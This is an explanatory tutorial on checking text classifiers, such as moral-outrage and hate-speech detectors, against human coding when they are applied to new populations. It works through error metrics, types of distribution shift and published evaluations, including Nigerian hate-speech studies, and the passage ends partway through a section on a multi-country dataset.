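# Validating text classifiers against human coding outside their training domain

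## What a text classifier is and how its errors are counted

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text a category, such as "expresses moral outrage" or "does not". Social scientists use classifiers to measure things in collections too large for anyone to read. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (Wankmüller, 2021) lists populism, policy topics and political attitudes among the concepts that researchers have measured this way. *How we do things with words* (Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of the Movember health campaign in which researchers labelled a small set of texts and then used a classifier to extend the analysis to more than 90,000 participants.

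Suppose a researcher has a classifier that detects moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at something the writer considers a moral wrong. Its makers developed it on American political tweets, and it did well in their tests. The researcher now wants to run it on tweets from another country. The classifier will return a label for any text, whether or not the label is correct. The usual way to check the labels is validation, in which people label a sample of the new tweets by hand and the researcher compares their labels with the classifier's. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues call validity tests essential whenever anyone applies their Digital Outrage Classifier to a new sample.

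### How people make a classifier

Most classifiers of this kind are supervised, meaning they learn from texts that people have already labelled. The work starts with a codebook, the written rules human coders use to assign categories. Nguyen and colleagues describe a procedure in which a political scientist first writes rules from theory, without looking at examples. She then tries the rules on a sample of texts, finds what they omit and where they are confusing, and revises them, often with a second researcher. This usually takes several rounds.

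Good coding rules cover unclear cases as well as clear ones. The codebooks in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) have a rule for texts that belong to the category, a rule for texts that do not, and a rule for tricky ones. For outrage, a tricky case might be sarcasm or a tweet that quotes someone else's anger. The labels also need documentation, so that if a column holds the values 1, 0 and −1, other users can find out what each number means. According to *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), social scientists largely agree on such standards but are still a long way from meeting them.

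Once coders have labelled enough texts, an algorithm learns to reproduce their labels. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give a small example that uses logistic regression, one of the simpler algorithms, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier turns each review into six numbers, called features, including the count of positive words, the count of negative words and whether the word "no" occurs. Each feature has a weight, such as 2.5 for the count of positive words and −5.0 for the count of negative words. For a review with three positive and two negative words, the weighted sum of all six features plus a constant is z = 0.833. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns that sum into a probability of 0.70, which is the classifier's score. Because the score is above the threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the review positive.

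To find good weights, the training algorithm computes a score for a labelled text, compares it with the human label, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It measures the error by a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. With a score of 0.70, the penalty is 0.36 if the coders called the review positive and 1.20 if they called it negative. The average penalty over all the training texts is the training loss.

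Newer classifiers don't need hand-picked features. Researchers start with a language model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of general text, and adjust it using the labelled examples. Wankmüller compared three such models with conventional algorithms on British parliamentary speeches, tweets about abortion and Wikipedia discussion comments, and the language models did better on all three datasets. They also need fewer labelled examples than a neural network trained from scratch. They still produce a score for each category, and researchers check it in the same way.

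That check uses a held-out set, which is labelled texts that the makers keep out of training. A classifier can fit its training texts closely and still do badly on others, so the makers report its results on the held-out set. If labelled texts are scarce, they may use cross-validation instead. They divide the texts into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth. They repeat this until every part has served as the test, then average the results. With either method, the test texts come from the same collection as the training texts. The American developers in the example tested on American tweets, so a good result is evidence of how well the classifier works on tweets of that kind.

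### What a domain is

The source domain is the population the training texts came from, and the target domain is the new population. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, formally define a domain as a feature space together with a probability distribution over it, which means the range of texts that can occur and how often each kind occurs. Many learning algorithms assume that training and test texts come from the same distribution. Ramponi and Plank write that performance drops when they do not.

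In practice people use the word "domain" much more loosely, for a topic, a genre, a style or whatever a given dataset contains. Linguists have a more orderly vocabulary. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) separates three sources of variation: dialect, which depends on who is writing; register, which depends on the social situation; and period. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, adds topic, medium and the writer's age, and treats a domain as a region with blurred edges in a space of many dimensions, some of them unknown.

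The blurred version is probably more useful for the outrage researcher, because moving to another country changes the language or dialect, the parties and the scandals all at once, and possibly also the years the tweets come from and the kind of person who tweets about politics. Even texts from the same platform can belong to different domains. Plank used text from the *Wall Street Journal* to train a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, then tested it on two samples of tweets. It labelled 98 percent of the words correctly in further text from the newspaper, but 92 percent in the first sample of tweets and 67 percent in the second. About half of the words in the second sample had never occurred in the training text, compared with 28 percent in the first.

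### Counting the errors

The figures in the rest of this example are invented. The outrage classifier's developers tested it on 1,000 source tweets that they had kept out of training. The researcher then drew 1,000 target tweets at random and had coders label them. Each tweet falls into one of four cells, depending on how the coders labeled it and how the classifier labeled it.

| Source tweets | Coders: outrage | Coders: no outrage | Total |
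|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: outrage | 320 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 380 |
| Classifier: no outrage | 80 (false negatives) | 540 (true negatives) | 620 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

| Target tweets | Coders: outrage | Coders: no outrage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: outrage | 50 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 140 |
| Classifier: no outrage | 50 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 860 |
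| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Every common measure of performance comes from these cells. In the formulas below, TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.

| Measure | Formula | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: share of all tweets that express outrage | (TP + FN) / all | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy: share of all labels that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 0.86 | 0.86 |
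| Precision: share of flagged tweets that express outrage | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Recall: share of outrage tweets that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate: share of other tweets that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.82 | 0.42 |

The classifier works less well on the target tweets than in its training domain, but accuracy alone doesn't show this because it is identical in both. Among the target tweets, the classifier misses half of those that contain outrage, and 90 of the 140 it flags contain none.

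Accuracy can stay the same when recall falls because it is an average of two success rates, weighted by each group's share of the tweets. One is recall, the share of outrage tweets that the classifier labels correctly. The other is the share of all other tweets that it labels correctly, which equals one minus the false positive rate. Accuracy is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.86 for the source tweets and 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.86 for the target tweets. The fall in recall is offset because outrage tweets make up only a tenth of the target tweets, and the classifier does better on the other tweets in both sets.

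A program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.90 on the target tweets, higher than the real classifier's. Jurafsky and Martin give a more extreme example, in which a company wants to find tweets about its pies. If 100 tweets in a million are about the pies, a program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99 percent accurate but has a recall of zero.

Precision depends on prevalence. If recall had held at 0.80 in the target country, the classifier would have found 80 of the 100 outrage tweets. With the same 90 false positives, its precision would have been 80/170, or 0.47. Most of the fall from 0.84 therefore comes from outrage being rarer, and the rest comes from the loss of recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, isolate this effect with 20 cases and a classifier that correctly labels about 60 percent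 of the positives and 60 percent of the negatives. With ten of each, precision is 0.6. With five positives and fifteen negatives, precision drops to 0.33, while accuracy stays at 0.6. Low precision in a new population is therefore a problem for anyone using the flagged texts, but it does not by itself show that the classifier has become worse at telling the categories apart. The fall in recall is better evidence of that, since a change in prevalence alone would leave recall unchanged.

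F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier needs both to be high to get a good F1. A program that flagged every target tweet would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a researcher who minds missed outrage more than false alarms.

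When there are more than two categories, researchers either compute a measure for each category and average the results (the macro-average) or pool the decisions for all categories and compute the measure once (the micro-average). In an email example from Jurafsky and Martin, precision is 0.86 for spam, the largest category, 0.52 for normal mail and 0.42 for urgent mail. The micro-average is 0.73 and the macro-average is 0.60.

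All of these figures hold for one threshold. Average precision covers every threshold. It averages the precision at each step as the threshold falls, weighted by the gain in recall. The *average_precision_score* function in the Python library scikit-learn defines it as AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ, where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the nth threshold. This is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores about the prevalence, which would be 0.40 for the source tweets and only 0.10 for the target tweets.

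### Reliability, validity and the human reference

In the two tables, the coders' labels count as correct, but they may be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish between the reliability and validity of a measurement. Labels are reliable if coders give the same answers when they label the same tweets twice or separately from one another. Researchers usually report reliability with a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Validity means that the labels capture the intended concept.

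Labels can be reliable without being valid. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a study of hate speech on Reddit in which researchers labelled posts by forum and counted those from two banned forums as hate speech. These labels were repeatable because a post's forum does not change. But some posts in the banned forums were not hateful, and the words that best distinguished those forums included the forums' own names. The researchers had to return to a legal definition of hate speech and remove by hand the words that did not fit it. Similarly, coders in the outrage example could agree on nearly every tweet while applying an idea of outrage that makes little sense in the target country.

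Concepts like outrage have no definitive correct labels. Scholars define them differently, and coders' politics or what they have just read can affect what they see in a text. Wankmüller notes evidence that people are not very reliable coders, but still treats comparison with human coding as the best procedure available. This seems right, because outrage in a tweet depends on what the words mean to people, and a person who knows the language and the setting is better placed to judge this than any instrument that could be used to check their judgment. Strictly, a "false positive" is therefore a disagreement between the classifier and the coders, and some of those disagreements will be the coders' mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues go further and suggest that accuracy may reflect reliability more than validity. They recommend that researchers look again at texts from the whole range of scores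 and check whether both the human and the machine labels make sense given the definition.

Validating a classifier in a new population involves the following steps. They are not strictly sequential, because researchers often have to return to the codebook when they find a problem.

1. Define the category for the target population and write the codebook.
2. Read some target texts alongside the classifier's labels, to catch obvious failures early.
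3. Draw a proper sample of target texts and have coders label it without seeing the classifier's output.
4. Measure how well the coders agree with one another, and then how well the classifier agrees with them.
5. Decide whether the classifier is good enough for the purpose, and adapt it if not.
6. Use the hand-coded sample to correct the final counts and comparisons.

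## Why low training loss does not show that the classifier works on a new population

The developers of the outrage classifier adjusted its weights until the training loss was small. Suppose they had n labelled source tweets, and write xᵢ for a tweet and yᵢ for the coders' label. The training loss of a classifier h is then

L(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty for one tweet, such as the negative logarithm in the film review example. The researcher in the other country needs to know something else, the target error. This is the probability that the classifier mislabels a tweet drawn at random from the target population T:

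ε_T(h) = E_T [1(h(x) ≠ y)]

E_T is the average over all target tweets, and the expression in brackets equals 1 when the classifier's label is wrong and 0 when it is right. The training loss includes no target tweets, so the developers can bring it close to zero without learning anything about the target error.

Two gaps separate these quantities. Write ε̂_S(h) for the share of training tweets that the classifier mislabels and ε_S(h) for the share it would mislabel in the whole source population. Then

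ε_T(h) = ε̂_S(h) + [ε_S(h) − ε̂_S(h)] + [ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)]

The first bracket is the generalization gap, between the training tweets and unseen tweets from the same population. The second is the domain gap, between the source and target populations. A held-out set measures only the first. If the developers had tested on a million American tweets instead of 1,000, they would know ε_S(h) more precisely but would know no more about the domain gap.

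The same breakdown works for other kinds of error, but the size of the domain gap depends on which kind is measured. In the running example, the overall error rate is 0.14 in both populations, so the domain gap is zero. For the share of outrage tweets that the classifier misses, the gap is 0.30, which equals the fall in recall.

### Three kinds of shift

A domain gap can have different causes, which require different remedies. In the usual notation, p(x) is how often each text occurs, p(y) is how common each label is, and p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the text.

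In covariate shift, the texts change but the right label for any given text does not, so p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. For example, people in the target country might express much of their outrage through sarcasm, as in "Another new car for the minister, how lovely for him". Coders in either country would label that tweet as outrage, but the classifier never learned to recognise it because few American tweets looked like it. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a real case in which a classifier of toxic internet comments was applied to comments that mention women and to the remaining comments. The classifier lost accuracy on a subgroup of the comments that mention women. Statistical tests found evidence that the loss was due to a change in the kinds of comments (p = 0.00), but no evidence that the labels had changed for similar comments (p = 0.83). Comments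 in that subgroup were more often about politics, race and identity.

In label shift, the prevalence of each category changes while the texts within it stay the same. After an election, for example, there may be fewer outraged tweets, though outraged and calm tweets each read as they did before. Zhang and Batista (2026) note in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that the mix of categories in social media posts changes with trending topics and with who is posting.

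In concept shift, the correct label for the same text changes between populations, so p(y|x) changes. For example, "That speech was wicked" is condemnation in one community and praise in another. A classifier that learned the American usage will mislabel such sentences in the target country, however well it learned that usage.

A move to another country probably involves all three. In the running example, label shift can't be the whole explanation, because it would have left recall at 0.80, but the figures don't distinguish between the other two. The classifier misses half of the outrage, perhaps because people express it in unfamiliar ways or because familiar words mean something else. The researcher would have to read the missed tweets to find out.

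### What a change in prevalence does to precision

Label shift is the mildest of the three, but when a category becomes much rarer, the fall in precision can still make the flagged texts useless. With prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose we apply a different classifier, with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, to 100,000 tweets from each of two populations.

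| | Prevalence 31% | Prevalence 0.16% |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage tweets | 31,000 | 160 |
| Outrage tweets flagged | 24,800 | 128 |
| Other tweets | 69,000 | 99,840 |
| Other tweets flagged | 3,450 | 4,992 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.025 |

About seven in eight flagged tweets contain outrage where it is common, but only one in forty do where it is rare. To reach a precision of even 0.50 in the second population, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.0013, roughly a fortieth of its current rate. Such an extreme contrast can arise in practice because developers often pick training texts that are likely to belong to a rare category, since coders would otherwise have to read thousands of texts to find a handful of examples. The category is then far more prevalent in the training data than in any population the classifier will be used on.

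The scores need correcting as well. Suppose that half of the source tweets with a score of 0.50 express outrage, as they should if the score is a true probability. Source prevalence is 0.40 and target prevalence is 0.10, so under label shift Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by (0.10/0.90)/(0.40/0.60), or one sixth. A target tweet with the same score then has only a 0.14 probability of expressing outrage. This correction requires the target prevalence, which nobody knows before coding. Zhang and Batista estimate it from unlabelled texts, updating the estimate and adjusting the scores with each new text. Their method beat earlier ones on two collections of images, but it assumes that the texts within each category have not changed.

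### When reweighting the source texts works

If the shift is of a known kind, a researcher can sometimes estimate the target error from labelled source texts by giving more weight to those that resemble the target. This is importance weighting. Under covariate shift, the formula is

ε_T(h) = E_S [w(x) · 1(h(x) ≠ y)], with w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 source tweets are sarcastic, and the classifier gets 40 of them and 100 of the other 900 wrong. Suppose also that in a third country, 30 percent of tweets are sarcastic instead of 10 percent. To estimate the error there, we give each sarcastic source tweet a weight of 3 and each of the others a weight of 0.78. The estimated error is (40 × 3 + 100 × 0.78)/1,000, or about 0.20, compared with 0.14 in the source sample. This estimate is right if the labels for sarcastic and other tweets carry over and the classifier's error rate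 within each group is the same in both countries. It doesn't require anyone to label tweets from the third country.

Weighting the source texts can't help with new texts that have no counterpart among them, because there is nothing to weight. This is a problem for language, where new words are common, as in the tweets that Plank tested.

Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead and equal p_T(y)/p_S(y). *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two sets of weights give different answers from the same data, and that the data can't be used to tell which is right. The paper's proof uses overlapping bell curves, but the running example shows the same thing. Suppose the researcher has the labelled source tweets and knows only that the classifier flagged 140 of the 1,000 target tweets. Under covariate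 shift, with the flag as a tweet's only feature, the shares of flagged and unflagged tweets that express outrage stay the same as in the source (320/380 and 80/620), which gives a prevalence of 0.229. Under label shift, recall and the false positive rate stay the same instead, so the prevalence π must satisfy 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.14, which gives 0.057.

| Estimate for the target tweets | Assuming covariate shift | Assuming label shift | From the coders |
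|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Recall | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Error rate | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The estimate of outrage is four times as high under one assumption as under the other. Each assumption is close on one measure and badly wrong on another, and the researcher could not tell which is which without the last column.

Reweighting cannot correct for concept shift. Suppose "wicked" is praise in the target country and ten times as common there. Source tweets containing the word get about ten times the weight but keep their American labels. The classifier flagged those tweets and the American coders agreed, so the estimated accuracy goes up, even though each such flag in the target country is a false positive. Most published methods share this weakness. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026),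 methods for estimating performance without current labels commonly assume that p(y|x) has not changed.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

A researcher who can't estimate the target error might settle for a limit on how bad it could be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples of unlabelled texts grow, it is

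ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The target error is at most the source error, plus a measure of how different the two collections of texts are, plus λ. The last term, λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), is the combined error of h*, the single classifier that does best on both populations together.

The divergence d is defined by comparing how often two classifiers of the type in use, such as two logistic regressions with different weights, disagree on source texts and on target texts. It is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of such classifiers. This definition makes the proof short. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target texts. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source texts by at most ½d, and their disagreement rate on source texts is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up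 gives the bound.

Measuring disagreement doesn't require the correct labels, so unlabelled texts are enough to estimate d. A practical approximation is to train another classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If it succeeds easily, the domains are far apart. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, with clothing reviews as the target, and found that more distant source domains led to higher target error. However, the distances were of little use for guaranteeing low error, because for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss.

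The last term, λ, is harder to estimate because it includes the target error of h*, which can't be measured without target labels. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not have needed to adapt a source classifier. They treated λ as negligible for product reviews because a classifier that gives weight to positive and negative words should work for any product. That assumption seems fair for kitchenware and clothing, but it is much less safe for outrage in two countries, where the words that express blame may differ.

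λ can be large even when the divergence is zero. If the target texts were identical to the source texts but every correct label were reversed, no program could tell the two collections apart, so the divergence would be zero. But any classifier's source and target errors would add up to 1, so λ would be 1, and a classifier with a source error of 0.14 would have a target error of 0.86. Divergence can also overstate the risk of error, since a program may separate American tweets from foreign ones perfectly by the names of places and politicians, which have no bearing on outrage. *Domain Divergences* (2020) examined how well a range of such measures predict drops in performance on language tasks, but had to assume throughout that p(y|x) was unchanged, because checking this requires labels in the target domain.

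### Classifiers with equal source scores can differ on the target

The same training procedure could have produced many different classifiers, so a given classifier's behaviour on a new population may depend partly on chance.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out source data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the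 ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

Underspecification is a separate problem from a misleading source domain. It occurs when the source data contain too little information to favour a good rule over a poor one, so the random seed determines which rule the classifier learns. An example of a misleading source domain is the skin cancer classifier, cited by D'Amour and colleagues, that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict the diagnosis in the training images, so any classifier that did well on those images would have tended to use them, and retraining would have reproduced the fault.

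McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to classify whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of their final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on held-out sentences from the source data. They then tested the copies on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. A copy that labels a pair as implication whenever the two sentences share their words will do well on the source data, where that shortcut usually works, and fail on every swapped pair. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on the same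 100 models which found that those using the shortcut and those using syntax occupy separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights, so it was not possible to tell from a low loss which rule a model had learned.

Larger models have not removed the problem. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) adapted models with up to 32 billion parameters to the same task, using 128 examples, and tested each on seven other datasets. One model averaged 86.0 percent on one of these and 49.7 percent on another, where guessing would score 50. They also tested whether success on one new dataset correlated with success on another, after controlling for performance on the source data. The correlation was positive for some models and pairs of datasets and negative for others, with no general pattern. They studied only this one task, but the result is a reason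 not to assume that an outrage classifier that worked in Canada will also work in Kenya.

An outrage classifier could go wrong in the same way. Two copies could score equally on American tweets even if one relies on words of blame that people use in many countries and the other on the hashtags of American scandals. A researcher who retrains a published classifier from its code and data also produces a new copy, and validation of the original may not apply to it.

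### Predicting target accuracy without labels

The worst cases are possible but may be unusual. Several groups have found regularities that let them predict a classifier's accuracy on a new population from unlabelled texts, often quite well.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of image classifiers of many types and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points for most pairs of datasets fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained over 99 percent of the variance for several pairs and 98 percent for satellite images from later years. The classifiers usually lost accuracy on the target, but by a predictable amount. Finding the line still requires labeled target data, and some shifts have no such line. For example, models that were 95 percent accurate on the source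 tissue slides ranged from about 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent on slides from a new hospital.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimated accuracy on target data without labelling it. They measured how often two neural networks give the same answer on source data and on target data. Where plotting target accuracy against source accuracy gave a line, plotting agreement the same way gave a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. A researcher could therefore train several outrage classifiers, compute their agreement on unlabelled tweets from both countries, fit the line and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. Where the pattern held, predictions were within about two percentage points on average. On the tissue slides, where accuracy did not follow a line, the agreement points were scattered too, which suggests that researchers can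 use agreement to check whether the method applies. Most of this evidence comes from images, but *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports the same pattern for language models trained to answer questions.

Average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, needs only one classifier and a measure of its confidence, for example the probability it gives to the label it chose. In the running example, the researcher would set a confidence threshold so that 14 percent of the source tweets fall below it, matching the source error of 0.14. If 25 percent of the target tweets fall below that threshold, the estimated target error is 0.25. The estimates were off by 1.6 percentage points on average for Amazon reviews from new reviewers, and by 7.1 for a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The errors were larger, averaging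 between 7 and 18 points, in four image collections where the target contained subgroups absent from the training data. A new country looks more like this case than like a new batch of reviewers.

Models that perform better on the source data can also perform worse on the target data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced the same reversal with coloured images of digits by combining a misleading colour cue with wrong labels in the training data. Source and target accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose. Hand-coded labels for a concept like outrage always contain some errors, so this reversal is a realistic possibility for social scientists.

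Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this type can work in general. Even someone who knows the full source distribution and exactly how often each text occurs in the target can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there only if a further assumption fixes p(y|x) for the target. If two countries had exactly the same tweets, but "wicked" was praise in one and blame in the other, any procedure that uses only the tweets would return the same estimate for both and be wrong in at least one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies similar reasoning to classifiers that return a set of possible labels. Without target labels, no rule can guarantee useful sets under every kind of shift, but guarantees are possible if the shift is assumed to be purely covariate shift or purely label shift.

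An impossibility proof covers the worst case, so the methods also need testing on ordinary text. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to the outrage example in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* They applied classifiers of offensive language to tweets from 15 American cities and used a second model to predict which tweets a classifier would get wrong. They then checked whether these predictions ranked the cities correctly by accuracy, not whether they gave each city's exact accuracy. The best predictor, a language model, reached an average rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. A simple measure of drift in meaning scored 0.04. On Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, the language model scored about zero, and the best of the other predictors reached 0.39. Rammouz and colleagues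 attribute the weaker results on reviews to the categories having such similar accuracies that small errors changed the order. All of the tweets came from one country, so this test was easier than the one the outrage researcher faces.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on a classifier's own outputs become less accurate under shift because the classifier's biases also affect them. It proposes combining the classifier's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measuring how closely the classifier agrees with the combination. This method improved on earlier ones across a range of datasets. For outrage, its success would depend on whether the general-purpose model can classify the target country's tweets accurately, which would also need validation.

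Label-free estimates are probably most useful for deciding which populations to code first, if a researcher has fifteen populations and money to code three. They are a poor substitute for human coding, partly because most of them estimate accuracy. In the running example, accuracy is the same for both sets of tweets, so even a perfect estimate of it would have missed the fall in recall.

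## How much performance has fallen on new populations

Several groups have hand-coded texts from new populations to measure how much performance classifiers lose on them, and the losses cover most of the range from none to nearly total. The new population may not account for all of a measured loss, because researchers have often also selected the test texts differently, for example at random instead of by keyword. That change can lower a score by itself.

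### An American hate speech classifier on Nigerian tweets

In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) ran a test that can tell the two apart. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users who gave a location in Nigeria. About 77 percent of the tweets were in English and 7 percent in Nigerian Pidgin, with smaller shares in Hausa and Yoruba. Four Nigerian coders, one from each of the four largest ethnic groups, labelled 35,976 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, with three coders reading each tweet. A tweet counted as hateful if it attacked someone for a characteristic such as gender or race, and as offensive if it was insulting but did not attack anyone for such a characteristic.

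The researchers chose 1,607 training tweets using keywords. They found another 2,405 by active learning, in which they trained a classifier, labelled 100 of the tweets it scored highly, retrained it with the new labels, and repeated this 25 times. Between a quarter and a third of these training tweets were hateful. They tested on 1,965 tweets that their classifiers had scored highly, half of which were hateful, and on 29,999 tweets drawn at random, of which only 0.16 percent were hateful.

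The table gives average precision for the hateful category, as a percentage. XLM-T and BERTweet are language models trained on tweets in general, and NaijaXLM-T is a model the researchers trained further on Nigerian tweets.

| Classifier | Own held-out set | High-scored Nigerian tweets | Random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T with American labels | 84.2 | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| XLM-T with Nigerian labels | 79.0 | 84.5 | 22.5 |
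| BERTweet with Nigerian labels | 83.6 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| NaijaXLM-T with Nigerian labels | 83.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 |
| GPT-3.5 with instructions only | none | 60.3 | 3.1 |

The classifier trained on American labels did as well on its own held-out set as any of the others. On the high-scored Nigerian tweets, it did little better than random guessing, which would have scored about 50 because half of them were hateful. On the random tweets, it scored 0.6, and guessing would have scored 0.16. Some of its errors came from words that are hateful in the United States but harmless in Nigeria. For example, it gave very high scores to a Hausa greeting meaning "How are you" because one of the words is spelled like an American slur for Jews. This is a case of concept shift, and more American examples would not have corrected it.

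The drop from 84.2 to 0.6 can't all be attributed to the move to Nigeria, because the best classifiers with Nigerian labels also fell, from about 83 to 34, without changing country. Much of their fall is due to how rare hateful tweets are in the random sample, since precision drops with prevalence. A Nigerian-trained classifier that flagged 1 percent of the random tweets found about 60 percent of the hateful ones, which works out to roughly one correct flag in ten. With the same recall and false positive rate in a set where 30 percent of tweets were hateful, about 97 percent of its flags would have been correct.

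How the researchers picked the training tweets also matters. Among the hateful tweets, 7.5 percent of those in the keyword sample contained none of the keywords, compared with 93.8 percent of those in the random sample. A search for those keywords would therefore miss most hate on Nigerian Twitter, and the hate it misses is presumably harder to recognise.

Testing classifiers on the same random tweets shows the effect of domain, because rarity and sampling are then the same for all of them. On those tweets, the best Nigerian-trained classifier scored 34 and the American-trained one 0.6. Most of that gap comes from the labelled examples, since the same language model, XLM-T, scored 0.6 when trained on American labels and 22.5 when trained on Nigerian ones. The remaining 11 or 12 points come from starting with a language model better suited to the material. Some of the gap may also reflect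 different definitions, because the Nigerian team labelled its training and test tweets by the same rules, while the American data was labelled by different ones.

Training on labels from the right country was not enough for good performance. Tonneau and colleagues also tried two existing Nigerian datasets, one limited to hate against Fulani herdsmen and the other to tweets from a protest movement and the 2023 presidential election. After training on these, XLM-T scored 3.3 and 1.9 on the random tweets. It had learned little about misogyny from the herdsmen data, for example.

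All the figures for random tweets rest on 49 hateful ones. The reported 95 percent intervals are 34.0 ± 4.4 for the best classifier and 0.6 ± 0.1 for the American-trained one, so the best classifier clearly scored higher, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The recall of 60 percent is much less certain, since it represents about 29 of the 49 tweets and sampling error alone could move it by about 14 points either way.

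A classifier with an average precision of 34 can still be good enough for some purposes. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) reports a field experiment that used NaijaXLM-T to find Nigerian users who engaged in ethnic hate. Users qualified if they wrote, shared or liked at least two posts that the model scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 0.9 for hate and over 0.5 for having an ethnic target. The researchers read the posts of 50 randomly chosen users who qualified and found that about 80 percent had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. The strict threshold and the two-post requirement removed many false positives but also missed an unknown number of hateful users.

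### Eight languages and four countries on one day

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test beyond Nigeria. The researchers took all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022 and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English. Three coders labelled each of the 240,000 tweets. The researchers then tested the most downloaded open-source hate speech classifiers, two small general-purpose language models (Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B) and Perspective API, a widely used commercial detector of toxic language.

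Across all of these, average precision was 87.2 on functional tests (short sentences written to probe known difficulties), 40 on existing academic datasets, and 9.4 on the representative tweets.

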